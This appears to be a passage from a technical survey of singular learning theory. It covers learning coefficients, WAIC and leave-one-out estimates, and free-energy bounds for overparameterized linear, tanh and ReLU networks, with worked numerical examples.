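*A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance* (Okuno and Yano, 2021) studies the functional variance in linear regression with at least as many parameters as examples. It compares the loss of Gibbs predictions on the training labels with their loss on fresh labels at the same inputs. The total gap is exactly tr H at every n, where H is the matrix that turns the observed labels into fitted values.

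They prove that the functional variance estimates this gap with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, however many parameters there are. The proof assumes that the total variance of the inputs stays bounded and that the prior variance of each weight shrinks as 1/n. Together, these assumptions keep tr H bounded, so the theorem does not cover models that fit all their labels. For an exact fit, H is the identity matrix and the gap is n, but their finite-sample formula gives an expected functional variance of n/2.

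New inputs can make the problem much worse. Suppose a lookup table has a million adjustable weights, one for each possible input. Every true output is zero, the noise has unit variance, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 10. If 100 training examples are drawn at random, hardly any inputs repeat. The posterior mean then reproduces each training label to within 1%, while predictions at new inputs come almost entirely from the prior.

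| Lookup table, n = 100 | Excess over the entropy, nats per example |
|---|---|
| Bayes training loss | −0.16 |
| WAIC | 0.33 |
| Bayes test loss | 1.81 |
| Asymptotic formula, training | −5,000 |
| Asymptotic formula, test | 5,000 |

WAIC gives less than a fifth of the true excess because it uses only the spread of predictions at the training inputs, where the labels have narrowed the posterior. Exact leave-one-out cross-validation gives the correct value, 1.81, because when an example is removed, that example's weight goes back to its prior distribution.

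Leave-one-out can be approximated without refitting the model by weighting posterior samples by 1/p(X_i | w), to imitate the posterior without example i. In the lookup table these weights have infinite variance, and a few rare samples dominate the average. The variance becomes infinite once an example's own label accounts for more than half of its fitted value, and here it accounts for 99%.

*Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) provides warning signs for both methods. In its simulations, WAIC seemed unreliable whenever the posterior variance of any example's log-likelihood exceeded 0.4. Every example in the lookup table has a variance of about 0.49, above that threshold. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry trace WAIC's bias to the higher terms of a series expansion. The first three terms of WAIC match those of leave-one-out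 cross-validation, but the rest match those of the training loss. These later terms can matter when the prior is weak and the sample is small.

To stabilize the reweighting, they smooth the largest weights by fitting a heavy-tailed distribution to them. If the distribution's estimated tail index exceeds 0.7, they recommend either sampling again without the example in question or using K-fold cross-validation, which refits the model on K large subsets of the data. The raw weights in the lookup table have an index of 0.99.

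Vehtari and colleagues say that WAIC also has a larger bias than leave-one-out cross-validation in Gaussian processes, which place a Gaussian prior directly on functions. *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation approximations for Gaussian latent variable models* (2014) gives an exact leave-one-out formula for Gaussian processes with Gaussian noise, when the noise variance and the prior's settings are fixed. The formula needs only one matrix inverse, so neither WAIC nor reweighting is necessary in this case.

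### What researchers have measured in networks

Okuno and Yano also ran the most direct simulations of the functional variance in networks with more weights than examples. They trained tanh networks with 50 to 150 hidden units, then sampled near the trained weights with noisy gradient steps. At n = 50, where every network had more weights than examples, the estimated functional variance was 31% to 65% of the measured gap. At n = 1,000, it was 80% to 106% for the networks that still had more weights than examples.

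None of these networks came close to an exact fit. An exact fit to 50 noisy labels would give a total gap of 50, but the largest gap at that sample size was 15.9. The improvement with n is encouraging for WAIC in moderately regularized networks, but it does not extend to networks that memorize noise.

They compared the sum of the training loss and functional variance with tenfold cross-validation on seven real datasets of 208 to 949 examples, using networks of 700 to 1,800 weights. Across datasets, the sum had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the cross-validation results, compared with −0.75 for the training loss alone. Cross-validation was itself difficult because some refitted networks settled in different local optima, and the researchers left out a few unstable runs.

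Recent estimates of ν come from small models. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* reports simulations with 200 examples for a two-component Gaussian mixture and for reduced-rank regression, a linear model whose coefficient matrix is a product of two thin matrices. The measured test–training gaps agreed with 2ν/n within sampling error. However, neither experiment tested a model larger than the true one. The mixture had the true number of components and the regression had the true rank, so the only redundancy was a relabelling or a smooth change of coordinates, and ν equals λ in the limit.

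No one appears to have published an estimate of ν for a large network. Furman and Lau estimated the learning coefficient in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, but neither the learning coefficient nor local curvature is enough to determine ν. *Dead Directions* (2026) stresses that ν is an integral over the rescaled posterior on the set of best parameters, so it cannot be computed from a Taylor expansion along a training path.

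The closest large-scale evidence comes from Rosso and colleagues, who measured epistemic uncertainty, the extent to which sampled networks differ from their average prediction. In a realizable Bayesian model, this quantity tends to ν/n. For image classifiers, they found power laws in n whose exponents varied with the architecture and training method. With an optimizer designed to find flat minima, the uncertainty rose as n increased. Most of their samples came from dropout, ensembles or other approximations to the posterior, so ν cannot be calculated from these curves. The results do show that a 1/n decline cannot be assumed at the sample sizes people use.

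## How the learning coefficient changes as a network gets wider

The learning coefficient λ usually grows more slowly than the number of weights as a network gets wider, and in some networks it stops growing. Exact values are known for only a few architectures, and only when the network can express the true function. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) write in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* that calculating λ exactly is generally impossible in realistic machine learning problems.

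| Network | True function | Known about λ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, any depth | Any matrix the network can express | Exact value |
| tanh, one hidden layer, one input | Zero, or a smaller tanh network | Exact value |
| tanh, one hidden layer, several inputs | Zero, or a smaller tanh network | Upper bound |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | A ReLU network of the same size or smaller | Exact value, as a sum over groups of units |
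| ReLU, many layers | A ReLU network with fewer layers | Upper bound |

In this section, M is the number of inputs, H the number of units in a hidden layer, and N the number of outputs. The hidden weights connect the inputs to the hidden units, and the output weights connect the hidden units to the outputs.

### One input and one output

The simplest case is the tanh network a₁ tanh(b₁x) + ⋯ + a_H tanh(b_H x), which has d = 2H weights. If the true function is zero, then

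**λ = (H + s² + s)/(4s + 2),**

where s is the whole part of √H. Watanabe takes this formula from work that he and Miki Aoyagi published in 2005. For H = 128, s is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65. A regular model with the same 256 weights would have λ = d/2 = 128. Whenever H is a perfect square, λ is exactly √H/2, so a network needs four times as many units to double its λ. Adding a 129th unit raises λ by only 1/46, whereas two more weights in a regular model would raise it by 1.

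An argument Watanabe first used in 2001 explains these numbers. The power series of tanh contains only odd powers, so the network's output is a sum of terms in x, x³, x⁵ and so on. The coefficient of x^(2p−1) is proportional to a₁b₁^(2p−1) + ⋯ + a_H b_H^(2p−1). The network is close to the zero function only if all these coefficients are small.

Suppose every hidden weight is smaller than n^(−t) for some t between 0 and 1. This has prior probability of order n^(−Ht), which adds Ht log n to the free energy. But the small weights also shrink the coefficient of x^(2p−1) to order n^(−(2p−1)t). A coefficient is detectable from n examples only if its square exceeds about 1/n, which means (4p − 2)t < 1. The output weights have to cancel each detectable coefficient, and each cancellation adds ½[1 − (4p − 2)t] log n to the free energy.

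A larger t makes the first term larger and the second smaller. Their sum is smallest at t = 1/(4s + 2), where it equals the exact λ times log n. For H = 128, the small hidden weights contribute 2.78 to λ, and the cancellation of 11 coefficients contributes 2.87. This argument alone gives only an upper bound, because some other arrangement of the weights might have a smaller total, but the exact formula rules that out.

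### More inputs, more outputs and other true functions

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, extends the upper bound to any number of inputs and outputs and to a wide class of smooth activation functions. He describes the formula as a shopping problem. When the true function is zero, it works as follows:

- The shop has one shelf for each power p that appears in the activation function's power series, and every item on that shelf costs p.
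- The shelf holds one item for each combination of an output and a product of p inputs, with repeats allowed.
- The shopper has a budget of MH, the number of hidden weights, and wants at most NH items, the number of output weights.
- The shopper buys the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of an item.

For the tanh network with 128 units, an upper bound on λ is half the number of terms in the sum 1 + 3 + 5 + ... needed to reach 128, counting a fraction of the last term. The first 11 terms add up to 121, and the remaining 7 is 7/23 of the next term, 23. That makes about 11.30 terms, so the bound is 5.65, which is also the exact value of λ.

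The bound also depends on which powers of x appear in the activation function's Taylor series. With e^x − 1 in place of tanh, every whole-number power appears, so the sum runs 1 + 2 + 3 and so on. Reaching the total of 128 then takes 15.5 terms, and the bound rises to 7.75. For Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU with the formula x/(1 + e^(−x)), the powers are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the bound is 5.89.

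If the true function needs H* hidden units, each of them adds (M + N)/2 to the bound, as in a regular model, and the shopping rule applies only to the H − H* surplus units. For example, if a one-input, one-output tanh network with 128 units learns a function that needs 8, the true units add 8 and the 120 surplus units add 5.48, so λ is 13.48. Surplus units can also copy a true unit and share its output weight, instead of having weights near zero. In this kind of network, copying gives an equal or lower λ when there are at most nine surplus units. The smaller of the two values is the exact λ for one-input tanh networks.

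With two or more inputs, the formula may overestimate λ, because its proof covers only part of the neighborhood of the chosen parameter and λ could be smaller in the rest. This happens in Kurumadani's example of a linear network with H inputs, H hidden units and H outputs. When the true function is zero, the formula gives an upper bound of H²/2, but the exact value for even H is 3H²/8.

### Fixed and trained hidden weights

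In a July 2026 paper, Watanabe argues that the effects of singularities persist as networks get wider, provided that the hidden weights are also learned. One might expect these effects to vanish because, if the weights of a very wide network stay close to their random starting values, training becomes equivalent to regression with a fixed set of features, which is a regular problem.

He compares two ways of learning with the same tanh network. In single-layer learning, the hidden weights are a random draw from the prior and stay fixed, while the posterior covers only the output weights. In hierarchical learning, the posterior covers both sets of weights. Write F₁ and F₂ for the expected free energies of single-layer and hierarchical learning. Then

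**F₁(n) ≥ F₂(n)**

for every true distribution, every model of this two-part form and every n. Single-layer learning computes a marginal likelihood for each draw of the hidden weights, and F₁ averages minus its logarithm. Hierarchical learning averages the marginal likelihoods first and then takes minus the logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, the second order of operations can never give the larger result.

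Expected free energy minus nS is the sum of the expected test errors at all smaller sample sizes, so hierarchical learning has a lower or equal total error up to any n. The inequality does not guarantee a lower or equal error at each n. For that, Watanabe needs the further condition that F₁ − F₂ never decreases as n grows.

To find the size of the difference, he takes a true function of zero with unit Gaussian noise, inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1, and standard normal priors on all the weights. When M and N are much smaller than H, and H is much smaller than n, the expected test errors satisfy, up to terms that vanish relative to 1/n,

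G₁(n) = HN/(2n) and G₂(n) ≤ α(M) H^(M/(M+1)) N^(1/(M+1)) / n.

The factor α(M) is about 0.71 for one input and 1.26 for two, and it approaches e/2 (about 1.36) as the number of inputs grows. The first result is the regular value, which is half the number of output weights divided by n, although the remainder depends on the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix. This result holds for any activation function whose features are linearly independent. The second result requires an odd activation function, like tanh, whose power series contains every odd power.

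For a network with few inputs, the second bound grows much more slowly with width than the first. With 100 inputs, the exponent of H is 0.99, so almost all the reduction comes from the exponent of N, which falls from 1 to 0.01. Watanabe notes that with one output and many inputs, the bound for hierarchical learning is no better than the value for single-layer learning.

These formulas give the figures of 500,000/n and 13,737/n quoted earlier for M = N = 100 and H = 10,000. The second figure, for trained hidden weights, is too low to serve as a bound at this width. Watanabe derived its formula from a more general bound, Λ, by letting H grow without limit while M stays fixed, and with 100 inputs a width of 10,000 is far from that limit.

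Evaluating Λ directly gives 170,000, and the shopping rule gives the same value. With a budget of 1 million, the shopper spends 10,000 on all the items at price 1 and the remaining 990,000 on 330,000 items at price 3. That makes 340,000 items, and λ is half that number. A λ of 13,737 would correspond to an average price of about 36, which is reached only at around 10³⁵ hidden units.

The corrected test error is therefore 170,000/n with trained hidden weights, against 500,000/n with fixed ones. Training the hidden weights still cuts the test error by about two-thirds at large n, even though it doubles the number of learned weights. But the bound does not show λ growing more slowly than the width in a network of this shape. From a few hundred hidden units up to about 515,000, each additional unit raises the bound by 16.7, compared with 50 for λ when the hidden weights are fixed and 100 for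 half the number of weights.

Watanabe concludes that the infinite-width limit depends on how one takes it. With trained hidden weights, the posterior can also jump from one singularity to another as n increases, which he considers typical of hierarchical models. The theorem supports his case for singularities only for the redundant part of a network, since every hidden unit is redundant when the true function is zero. He offers no comparable theorem for the part needed to represent a nonzero function, and there he treats the two estimation errors as similar in size.

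### Networks in which λ stops growing

Linear networks replace the activation function with the identity, so the whole network computes a product of matrices. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the exact λ for any number of layers, any widths and any true matrix. For one hidden layer without biases, the formula reduces to λ = MN/2 as soon as H exceeds M + N − r, where r is the rank of the true matrix. Here are the values for 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a true matrix of zero:

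| Hidden units H | Half the number of weights, d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 2,187.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3,750 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |

However wide its hidden layer is, the linear network can compute only 100 × 100 matrices, each described by 10,000 numbers. λ therefore stops growing once the hidden layer is wide enough. The widest network in the table has 2 million weights but the same λ as an ordinary linear regression with 10,000 coefficients. In a tanh network, λ keeps growing as hidden units are added, because there is no such limit on the functions the network can compute.

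Adding depth can lower λ. If every layer has width 100 and the true matrix is zero, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 5,000 for one weight matrix, 3,750 for two and 2,750 for ten. Over the same range, d/2 rises from 5,000 to 50,000.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that λ in a linear network is half the codimension of the set of optimal weights. The codimension is the number of independent conditions that the weights must satisfy to produce the true matrix. When the true matrix is zero, the codimension does not depend on the order of the layer widths. A network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs therefore has the same λ, 500, as one with 1,000 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs.

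For analytic models in general, half the codimension of the optimal set is only an upper bound on the learning coefficient λ. In the one-input tanh network with 128 units, the optimal set has codimension 128, so the bound is 64, more than eleven times the exact value. The LessWrong post *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* originally gave λ as 64. Its author later accepted a correction but still maintained that the formula becomes accurate only at very large sample sizes.

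Aoyagi also shows that applying a softmax function, which turns the outputs into probabilities, lowers λ for a wide linear network without biases from MN/2 to M(N − 1)/2. In the example with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, λ falls from 5,000 to 4,950. This happens because adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the N − 1 differences between outputs matter. λ still doesn't depend on the width.

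A ReLU network with one hidden layer behaves like a collection of linear networks, because each unit is linear on the inputs that activate it and zero on the rest. Aoyagi sorts the units into groups and adds up the values of λ for the corresponding linear networks, counting the bias as one extra input. Once a group is wide enough, adding units to it does not raise λ. Units that output zero for every input, even after a small change in their weights, add nothing to λ. Nagayasu and Watanabe found a bound on λ for deep ReLU networks that likewise does not grow with superfluous layers.

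### How soon a small coefficient takes effect

A small λ means that the complexity part of the free energy eventually grows slowly with n, but it does not by itself determine how large n must be before λ log n describes that complexity. Linear, ReLU and tanh networks with one input, one output and 128 hidden units illustrate this. In each case, the true function is zero, all priors are standard normal and the loss is the population loss.

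In the linear network without biases, λ is ½. The product of the weight matrices is a single number with mean zero and prior variance 128. If the inputs have unit variance, the complexity is very close to ½ log(1 + 128n). At n = 10, this formula and the expansion ½ log n + ½ log 128 both give 3.58. The constant ½ log 128 is larger than the leading term ½ log n at this n, but it grows only as ½ log H. With the constant included, the expansion is accurate even at small n.

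The ReLU network has a bias on each hidden unit, and its inputs lie between −1 and 1. A unit outputs zero for every input if its bias is below minus the absolute value of its hidden weight, which has probability ¼ under the prior. All 128 units output zero with probability 4^(−128), so the prior volume of parameters with no excess loss is positive and λ is zero. But the complexity rises toward 128 log 4, or about 177, as n increases. The term λ log n is zero at every n and omits this constant, which grows in proportion to the width.

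The tanh network's λ of 5.65 comes from hidden weights that shrink like n^(−1/46). The calculation of λ assumes this factor is small, so that the coefficients of successive powers of x differ clearly in size. At n = 10⁶ examples the factor is still 0.74, and it falls to 0.1 only at n = 10⁴⁶.

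## Inequalities that hold at every sample size

The free energy formula describes the limit of large n, but some of the inequalities behind it hold at every n and for any number of parameters. The most useful one gives an upper bound on the expected complexity, E[F_n] − nS, that depends only on n, the prior and the excess loss K.

### The basic inequality

If the truth is realizable, then for every n

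**E[F_n] − nS ≤ −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.**

If the true distribution is not realizable, nL(w₀) replaces nS. The population-loss integral used in the earlier examples is therefore always an upper bound on the average complexity with real data.

The proof starts from the fact that F_n is the posterior average of the total training loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. Replacing the posterior with any other distribution ρ can only raise this sum. Now choose ρ before seeing any data and average over samples. The training loss averages to the population loss, which leaves

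E[F_n] − nS ≤ n × (average of K under ρ) + (divergence of ρ from φ).

The right side is smallest when ρ is proportional to exp(−nK)φ, and it then equals the integral above. Nagayasu and Watanabe obtain the same result from Jensen's inequality, as do Yamazaki and Watanabe (2012) in *Stochastic Complexity of Bayesian Networks*. Yamazaki and Watanabe add that integrating over a smaller region of weights can only raise the bound.

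Every choice of ρ gives a valid bound. The simplest is the prior itself, which has zero divergence, so the expected complexity is at most n times the prior average of K. This means the expected total loss during learning is no greater than that of predicting every example with weights drawn at random from the prior.

λ log n overestimates the complexity whenever it exceeds this ceiling. If λ is a million and the prior average of K is 1 nat, λ log n stays above the ceiling until n reaches about 1.7 × 10⁷. At a million examples, λ log n is 13.8 million nats, while the complexity is at most 1 million.

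In the earlier linear model with a million weights, 100,000 examples and prior variance 1/d, the average of K is ½ and the ceiling is 50,000, slightly above the exact population value of 47,655. With a prior variance of 1, the average of K is 500,000 and the ceiling is too high to be useful.

Another choice of ρ is the prior restricted to weights with K below some tolerance ε. Its divergence from the prior is −log V(ε), so

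E[F_n] − nS ≤ nε − log V(ε).

Setting ε = 1/n turns the rough volume argument for the free energy formula into a bound, 1 − log V(1/n), that holds at every n. The bound uses the actual prior volume at scale 1/n, even if that volume has not reached its limiting form. For K = x²y² on the unit square and n = 1,000, the bound is 2.96, compared with an exact population value of 2.09 and a leading term of 3.45.

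E[F_n] − nS is the sum of the expected test errors at all smaller sample sizes, so dividing any of these bounds by n gives a limit on the average of those errors. This step needs no condition on the variance or smoothness of the loss.

### What the constant contains in deep ReLU networks

Nagayasu and Watanabe's theorem for ReLU networks larger than the truth applies the basic inequality to a carefully chosen region of weights. The region has three kinds of restriction:

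- Weights that reproduce the true network must lie within about 1/√n of suitable values.
- Weights and biases entering a spare unit must be negative. The previous layer's outputs are never negative, so the spare unit outputs zero.
- In a superfluous layer, the weights between the units that carry the signal must be close to an identity matrix, with positive biases. The layer then passes the signal on linearly, and the output layer corrects for any change.

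Everywhere in this region, K is at most a constant divided by n. Only the first set of ranges shrinks as n grows, and each weight in it contributes ½ log n. For bounded inputs, the coefficient of log n is therefore half the number of parameters in the true network. The constant C includes everything else, mainly the lowest prior density in the region and the volume of the ranges that do not shrink.

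Fixing the sign of a weight under a symmetric prior halves the probability of the region, which adds log 2 to C. Fixing the signs of a million such weights would add about 693,000.

Suppose the true network has 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and one output. It has 231 parameters, so the coefficient of log n is 115.5, and the log n term is about 1,600 at a million examples. Suppose the learner has three hidden layers of 1,000 units, one of them superfluous. The superfluous layer has 990 spare units, each with 1,000 incoming weights and a bias. The proof fixes 990,990 signs in this layer alone, which adds about 687,000 to C. The log n term would not reach that size until n was around 10²⁵⁸³.

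Most of this contribution to C is avoidable. The spare units in the layer below already output zero, so the signs of the weights leaving them do not matter. Each spare unit in the superfluous layer needs only 10 negative weights and a negative bias, which reduces the number of fixed signs to 10,890 and their contribution to C to about 7,500. The coefficient of log n stays the same. A large C in this theorem therefore reflects the region the proof uses, and the network's actual free energy may be much lower.

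If the inputs are unbounded and can be negative, the coefficient can grow with width. A spare unit in the first hidden layer may then be active for some inputs, so the proof makes its outgoing weights shrink like 1/√n. In the example, this raises the coefficient from 115.5 to about 5,066.

Nagayasu and Watanabe also extend the theorem to true distributions that the network can only approximate, provided the smallest achievable divergence from the true distribution shrinks faster than 1/n. A fixed network with any approximation error violates this condition once n is large enough.

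Yamazaki and Watanabe prove a similar bound for Bayesian networks that use hidden variables to explain observed discrete ones. With ten binary observed variables and three hidden variables of four states each, the model has 649 parameters. If one hidden variable with two states is enough to describe the true distribution, the coefficient of log n is at most 18.5. Adding a fourth four-state hidden variable raises the parameter count to 2,572 but the bound on the coefficient only to 21.5. This theorem also holds at every n, but the proof shows only that the constant in it does not depend on n.

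### Matching bounds for products of powers

The population-loss integral also has a matching bound in the other direction. Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, take K to be a product of even powers of the parameters, the form that resolution of singularities produces. For a prior that is also a product of powers on the unit cube, they prove that

C₁ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) < ∫ exp(−nK) φ dw < C₂ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1),

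where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on n.

Their proof uses only elementary probability. Under the prior, −log K is a sum of independent exponential variables, and K is below ε when this sum exceeds log(1/ε). The chance of a very large sum depends mainly on the variables whose tail probabilities decay most slowly. Their decay rate is λ, and there are m of them.

The constants can depend strongly on the number of parameters. One example is a linear network with 100 layers of one unit each, a true output of zero and a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on each weight. Up to a constant factor, K is the product of the 100 squared weights. Here λ = ½ and m = 100, and −log K averages 200 under the prior, so a typical draw from the prior has an excess loss of around 10⁻⁸⁷.

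At a million examples, the basic inequality implies that the complexity is below 2 × 10⁻⁴². The leading term of the expansion alone gives 6.9, and including the log log n term and the constant gives 175. The lower bound on the integral holds at this n only if C₁ is below e⁻²⁵³. The asymptotic law becomes accurate only when log n is well above 200.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also give an exact expression for the integral with real data when all the exponential variables have the same rate. To show that the remainder is relatively small, they assume that the ratio of the noise in K_n to √(K/n) stays bounded over the whole parameter space as n grows. In a regular model, the largest value of this ratio grows roughly as √d, so the assumption does not give a uniform result for networks of increasing size.

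They then restrict ρ to distributions that treat the parameters as independent, a common shortcut called mean-field approximation. The resulting bound still has the correct coefficient λ, but it can miss the log log n term. For K = x²y² with a million examples, leaving x uniform and concentrating y near zero gives a bound of 6.48, while the exact value is 4.96.

### Wang and Yang's bound for more parameters than data

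Wang and Yang give a high-probability bound, at a given n, on the test error of a single parameter drawn from a posterior. They allow any loss function. R(w) is the excess loss under the chosen function, and R_n(w) is its average on the training data. Their posterior is proportional to exp(−ωnR_n)φ, where ω sets how much weight the data get. With log loss, ω = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

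Their main assumption controls how the excess loss ℓ(w) on one random example varies around its mean R(w). For some constants L and b, every w and every ω between −1/(2b) and 1/(2b), it requires

E exp(ω[ℓ(w) − R(w)]) ≤ exp(ω²L R(w)/2).

For small ω, this implies that the variance of ℓ(w) is at most L times its mean. *From Global to Local* (2025) lists a similar condition, relatively finite variance, among the requirements of Watanabe's theory. Wang and Yang's condition also controls the tails and has explicit constants. For squared loss with predictions bounded by B and noise of scale σ, they prove that it holds with L = 32B² + 4σ².

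Under this condition, their Theorem 5 states that for any ω below both 2/L and 1/(2b), with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior average of R is at most

**[2 / ((1 − ωL/2)ωn)] × [−log ∫ exp(−½(1 + ωL/2)ωnR) φ dw + log(2/δ)].**

The proof has three steps:

1. The moment condition bounds the posterior average of the population loss by the average training loss under any ρ, plus the divergence of ρ from the prior.
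2. A second use of the condition bounds that training loss by the population loss, for a ρ chosen before seeing the data.
3. Choosing the best such ρ combines the loss and divergence into a single integral.

The right side then no longer depends on the data. Watanabe's expansion contains an O_p(1) term because it tracks the random training loss over the whole parameter space. Wang and Yang avoid that term by using larger multiplying factors and adding log(2/δ).

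The integral form of the theorem covers d > n because it does not require d to be small. Wang and Yang then replace the integral with λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + C₀, where C₀ is independent of n. The general theorem does not limit how C₀ grows with d, so this second form can be far weaker. For example, when ω = 1/L, the integral contributes at most three times the prior average of R to the bound, regardless of the number of parameters, while the version with C₀ has no such limit.

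The theorem applies only to posteriors that give the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, so it does not cover ordinary Bayesian learning. At ω = 1, the first step of the proof would need the average of p(x | w)/p(x | w₀) over true data to be below 1 whenever w has positive excess loss. But for log loss and a realizable truth, this average is 1 when the model and the truth can produce the same outcomes.

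The reduction can be large. With squared loss, B = 10 and σ = 1, L is 3,204. At ω = 1/L, the value that minimizes the multiplying factor, a million examples count about as much as 620 would in an ordinary Bayesian posterior. For logistic loss, L is 8/(τ(1 − τ)) if each label has probability at least τ for every input. If τ is 0.01, L is about 808, and it is larger for labels that are nearly deterministic.

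### Testing the bound on matrix completion

Wang and Yang's most detailed application is matrix completion, which recovers a low-rank matrix from noisy observations of randomly chosen entries. Suppose the true matrix is 100 × 100 with rank 2, and the model represents it as the product of a 100 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 100 matrix, which gives 2,000 parameters. Their formula gives λ = 582 and m = 1, so λ log n is about 8,000 at a million observations.

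The stated order of the constant is the square of the inner width, times the sum of the two outer dimensions, times a logarithm. This is about 200,000 without L's contribution to the logarithm. The appendix also gives an explicit constant, whose first term alone is about 1.9 million.

The smallest multiplying factor is 4L/n, which is at least 128B²/n. No squared error can exceed 4B², so the bound is informative only when n is more than 32 times the quantity in brackets. With the explicit constant, that requires about 61 million observations, or around 6,000 for each entry of the matrix. Even without any constant, it would require about 230,000 observations, more than a hundred times the number of parameters.

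Most of the constant comes from changing coordinates to resolve the singularities. Wang and Yang's bound for an integral already in product form is much tighter. For K = x²y² at a million examples, it gives 5.97, about 1 above the exact value.

The basic inequality gives a much smaller bound for the same matrix model. Suppose the noise has unit variance and every parameter has a uniform prior between −1 and 1. Let the true matrix come from factors with entries of ±½ in two orthogonal components and zeros in the other eight. Then choose ρ as follows:

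- Each of the 400 parameters in the two true components is uniform within √(1,200/n) of its true value.
- Each of the 800 spare parameters in the second factor is uniform within √(900/n) of zero.
- The 800 spare parameters in the first factor keep their prior distribution, since the second factor multiplies them by something close to zero.

For every n from 4,800 upward, this gives

E[F_n] − nS ≤ 600 log n − 3,500.

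The coefficient is only 3% above λ, and the constant is negative. The table uses the unrounded bound for the two larger samples and, for the smallest, the upper bound given by the prior average of K.

| Observations n | λ log n | Upper bound on expected complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,020 | 618 |
| 10,000 | 5,360 | 2,003 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,041 | 4,750 |

With 1,000 observations, the model has twice as many parameters as data points, and λ log n overstates the complexity by a factor of at least 6.5. At a million observations, λ log n is still at least 69% too high, so the remainder in the free energy formula is below −3,290. The integral in Theorem 5 is smaller still, because it gives the data less weight. The constant of 1.9 million comes from loose estimates in the proof and is not evidence that the model is hard to learn.

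Wang and Yang's bound for deep ReLU networks combines Theorem 5 with Nagayasu and Watanabe's coefficient. Its constant is also independent of n, but they state no limit on how it grows with the network. Exact answers are easier to get in singular linear models with Gaussian noise. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) explains that elementary linear algebra gives both λ and the marginal likelihood in these models.

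### How low the free energy can be

Showing that λ log n is too small requires a lower bound, since an upper bound can only show that it is too large. One lower bound on E[F_n] − nS is zero, because this quantity is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions over whole samples.

Troiani and Murfet prove an inequality that holds for every individual data string, for computable models of discrete data whose probabilities stay above a fixed positive number. It compares the free energy with −log M, where M is the probability that a universal computer fed random bits produces an output beginning with that string. Programs of length ℓ bits contribute 2^(−ℓ) to M, so strings with short descriptions are more probable. The inequality is

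F_n ≥ −log M − constant.

The proof builds one program that samples the model's parameters at increasingly fine resolution while it generates data. The rounding error in the log probability of example t is at most 1/t², so the errors total at most π²/6, or about 1.64. The rest of the constant comes from the length of the program and of the model's description. A large network with a repetitive architecture can have a short description, so this constant need not grow in proportion to the number of weights. However, no algorithm can compute M, so the inequality does not give a numerical lower bound for a particular network.

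A more concrete lower bound follows from Wang and Yang's moment condition if the data count for less than in ordinary Bayes. Write A(s) = −log ∫ exp(−sR) φ dw for the population integral. The first step of their proof, together with Jensen's inequality, gives at ω = 1/L

**A(n/2L) ≤ E[−log ∫ exp(−nR_n/L) φ dw] ≤ A(n/L).**

A starts at zero and its slope never increases, so A(n/2L) is at least half of A(n/L). The population integral therefore gives the average complexity of this down-weighted posterior to within a factor of two, at every n and for any number of parameters. The inequality does not require A to have reached its λ log n form.

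In ordinary Bayes, where the likelihood has full weight, the same argument gives a lower bound of only zero because the average likelihood ratio is 1. The population integral can be much too high when d exceeds n. In the earlier linear model with unit prior variance, it was about nine times the average complexity with real data.

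## The effective learning coefficient before the limit is reached

The effective learning coefficient λ(n) is the slope of −log Z(n) against log n, where Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw is the population integral. It is defined at every n and tends to λ as n grows, but in some networks it is still far from λ at any sample size people use.

### The slope at a given sample size

Differentiating −log Z(n) with respect to n gives the average of K under the weight exp(−nK)φ. A small change in log n is a small change in n divided by n, so

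**λ(n) = n × (average of K under the weight exp(−nK)φ).**

With no data, λ(n) is zero. Running the calculation backwards recovers the complexity as an area:

−log Z(n) = ∫ λ(s) ds/s, for s from 0 to n.

The constant term of the free energy formula reflects how far λ(s) was above or below its limit on the way there.

For K = x²y² on the unit square, the earlier expansion gives λ(n) = ½ − 1/(log n + 1.96). This is 0.39 at a thousand examples and 0.44 at a million, so this small model is fairly close to its limit of ½. The linear model with d = 1,000,000 weights and prior variance 1/d is much further from its limit. Its effective coefficient is (d/2) × n/(n + d), which is about 45,000 at n = 100,000, while λ is 500,000.

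With real data, n times the expected Bayes test error plays the same role, because each new example raises the expected complexity by exactly that error.

LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, defined a learning capacity C(n) that is closely related to λ(n). They treat n as an inverse temperature, since with few examples many parameters remain plausible, much as a hot physical system visits many states. C(n) is the counterpart of heat capacity and equals −n² times the derivative of the expected test loss with respect to n. This is λ(n) minus the rate at which λ(n) rises with log n, so C(n) equals λ(n) where λ(n) is flat and is lower where λ(n) is rising. In the linear model at n = d, λ(n) is half its limit and C(n) is a quarter of that limit.

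LaMont and Wiggins call this shortfall high-temperature freeze-out, in which a weight adds almost nothing to the learning capacity as long as the prior determines the weight more precisely than the data do. They computed C(n) at n = 100 for a mixture of two exponential distributions, which has three free parameters. C(n) was 1.5, the regular value, when the true distribution was an even mixture of two distinct components, but 0.61 when one component was enough to describe it.

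The effective learning coefficient can also fall as n grows. One example is a normal distribution whose unknown mean must be a whole number in each dimension. Each dimension contributes about ½ to the coefficient until there is enough data to tell neighboring whole numbers apart, and then its contribution drops to zero.

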